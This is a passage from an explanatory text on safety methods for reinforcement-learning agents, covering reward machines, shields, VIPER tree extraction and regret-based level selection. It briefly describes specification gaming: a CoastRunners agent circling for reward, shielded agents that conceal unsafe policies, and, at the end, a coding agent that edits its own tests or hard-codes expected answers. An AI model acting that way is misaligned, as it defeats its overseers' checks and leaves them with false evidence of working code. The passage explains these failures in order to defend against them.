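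In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) deal with this by keeping a probability for each state of the machine instead of assuming that one is correct. Their system also learns the machine from the agent's experience. It looks for a short set of rules that explains the most reliable records, and starts again when a new record doesn't seem to fit. Its agents did about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than networks that had to remember the past without a machine. The system still has to be given the events to look for and an estimate of how reliable its sensors are.

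### Blocking actions that break a rule

A shield is a program between the agent and its environment that prevents actions that could break a written rule. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. The rule may cover several steps. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule against taking the same action three times in a row.

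*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes a valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open.

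The shield has to intervene before the water reaches an unsafe level. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres, so the shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

To find such limits automatically, the software treats the task as a game against the environment. It finds the states from which the agent can keep obeying the rule whatever the environment does, and blocks every action that might lead outside them. The game for the tank has only 602 states, and the software built the shield in less than a second.

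Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive round a block. The shield took two seconds to compute and acted when the car came within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, even early in training, and it learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the experiment, although it received a penalty for every crash. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield that made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out had no effect on how well the agent learned.

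The method provably prevents the agent from breaking the rule, however badly the agent has learned, as long as the environment does only what the designer's model allows. Under that model, the shield also blocks no action unnecessarily.

If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if the valve actually lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. In the game that produces the shield, any departure from the model counts as a win for the agent, so the software includes no plan for what to do afterwards.

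A shield can also hide what the agent has learned, so an agent that looks safe could behave much less safely once the shield is removed. If the shield replaces unsafe actions and the agent still gets the normal reward, training doesn't discourage the agent from choosing them. Penalizing the agent for corrected actions helps but doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

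Shields can also only block actions. A rule can forbid the boat in CoastRunners from hitting other boats, but the agent could obey it and still circle the lagoon. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early was a simple shield, and it ended the passing attack without helping KataGo judge rings of stones.

### Turning a network into a tree that a computer can check

Instead of restricting a network, researchers can copy its behaviour into something easier to analyse, such as a decision tree, which picks an action by asking simple questions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method for this called VIPER:

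1. Let the trained network play, and record what it does in each situation.
2. Fit a decision tree to these examples.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the collection, fit a new tree, and repeat.

The third step matters because a tree that makes small mistakes ends up in situations that the network never visits. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a bad action would greatly reduce the return. In Pong, for example, the choice of action matters much more when the ball is about to arrive than when it is far away. VIPER's tree played Atari Pong perfectly with 769 nodes (questions and final answers), while an earlier method without this weighting needed 7,967.

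The most instructive test used a toy version of Pong, in which a single paddle must keep a bouncing ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree had 31 nodes and got the maximum score, averaged over 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used a program to try to prove that the tree could never lose. The ball moves at least one unit up or down per step on a screen 20 units high, so it must return to the upper half within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. The program had to check only those 40 steps, because if the ball always returns in that time, the same argument applies again and the game never ends.

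The verification program found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake, so copying it into a tree had created the fault, although nobody could tell whether the network had other faults. Bastani and colleagues added one question to the top of the tree to handle this case, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked, but that changed the game rather than the tree.

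That kind of repair is much harder with KataGo, whose developers had to train it on more examples and then wait for the next attack. However, Bastani and colleagues' proof covers only a game without friction, in which the ball's speed stays within set limits. They couldn't prove the same thing for Atari Pong because they had no exact description of how the game works. Their proof that a cart keeps a pole balanced covers only the first ten steps and uses simplified physics.

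An agent with a perfect score and a successful proof can still lack something the designer wanted. In a balancing task, both the network and the tree earned the full reward, but neither was stable, so the pole would not settle back upright after a small push. The reward required only that the pole not fall too far.

Trees become unwieldy on harder tasks. For the simulated cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't follow such deep trees by hand, although a computer can still list the questions that led to any action. Some of this size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best balance between size and performance.

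Copying a network can also copy its shortcuts, unless the designer leaves out the inputs those shortcuts rely on. Bastani and colleagues gave their tree for Atari Pong the movements of the ball and its own paddle, but not those of the opponent's paddle, so it couldn't use that paddle to locate the ball. Blüml and colleagues note that agents with readable policies learned this shortcut when they could see the opponent. Limiting the inputs may therefore have contributed as much to reliability as using a tree, though only someone who already suspected the shortcut would know what to leave out.

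### Choosing training levels by regret

Designers can also change the training environment instead of the agent. Training on a few CoinRun levels with the coin in a different place changed what the agents pursued, but the designers had to know that the coin's position was the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to find such levels without knowing which wrong goal the agent might learn.

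Their method looks for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and what the agent gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. In an example with invented numbers, a mouse has learned to run to the corner of a maze, where the cheese usually is.

| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
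|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cheese walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trainer that chooses levels by regret picks the maze where the cheese is away from the corner, so the mouse has to practise there until it stops ignoring the cheese. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would instead waste time on the maze that nobody can solve.

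In the ideal version, training minimises the largest regret that any choice of levels could produce, an objective known as minimax regret. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level as well as possible, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels it meets later. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it could lose at most 0.01, compared with more than 0.45 in the earlier example of ordinary training.

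Real training can only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on random levels with two regret-based methods. One replays the levels with the highest estimated regret. The other, ACCEL, also edits these levels to make similar ones.

When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training worked only if the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at even lower shares. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training worked when the cheese was off the dish in about 1% of levels. ACCEL did best when it had the exact highest possible return for each level. It then resisted goal misgeneralisation in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested of levels that broke the usual pattern, down to one in 100,000.

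Outside small mazes, researchers usually can't calculate the best possible return, but they can estimate it using the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level. This estimate failed in a game with keys and chests, where training levels usually had few keys and many chests. In the rare levels with many keys and few chests, the agent seldom did well by chance, so the estimate was too low and the regret looked small. The method therefore neglected these rare levels, which were the ones that mattered. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

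The guarantee also covers only levels that the designer's software can produce. If no training level separates the two goals, replaying levels can't help. ACCEL could succeed if its edits could create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese, but the designer would have to allow that kind of edit. The nine-round arms race in Go used a similar idea, with new opponents instead of new mazes, and the final program still lost to attacks that were not found during those rounds.

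The reward must also be correct in the rare levels, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers are most likely to get it wrong. If the reward favoured the corner in a few strange mazes, regret-based training would prioritise those mazes and teach the mouse to go to the corner in them.

### Which kinds of structure survive more computing power?

Regret-based training fits Sutton's advice fairly well, because the designer supplies a way to search for useful levels and leaves the agent to discover what they have in common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the search to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a stronger system should be better at finding levels where an agent fails.

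Shields don't improve in this way, but the same shield can be used with a better agent. The computation needed to build one depends on the rule and the model of the environment, not on the size of the agent's network. The shield for the water tank would work just as well with a far more capable agent, as long as that agent could still control only the valve.

That condition is hard to meet for language-model agents. An agent that can run any command has far more than two actions, and nobody can write a complete model of what each command might lead to. Designers can still enforce narrow rules, such as a file permission that stops a coding agent from editing its own tests. This works much like a shield and doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, but it won't stop the agent from writing code that simply returns the expected answers.
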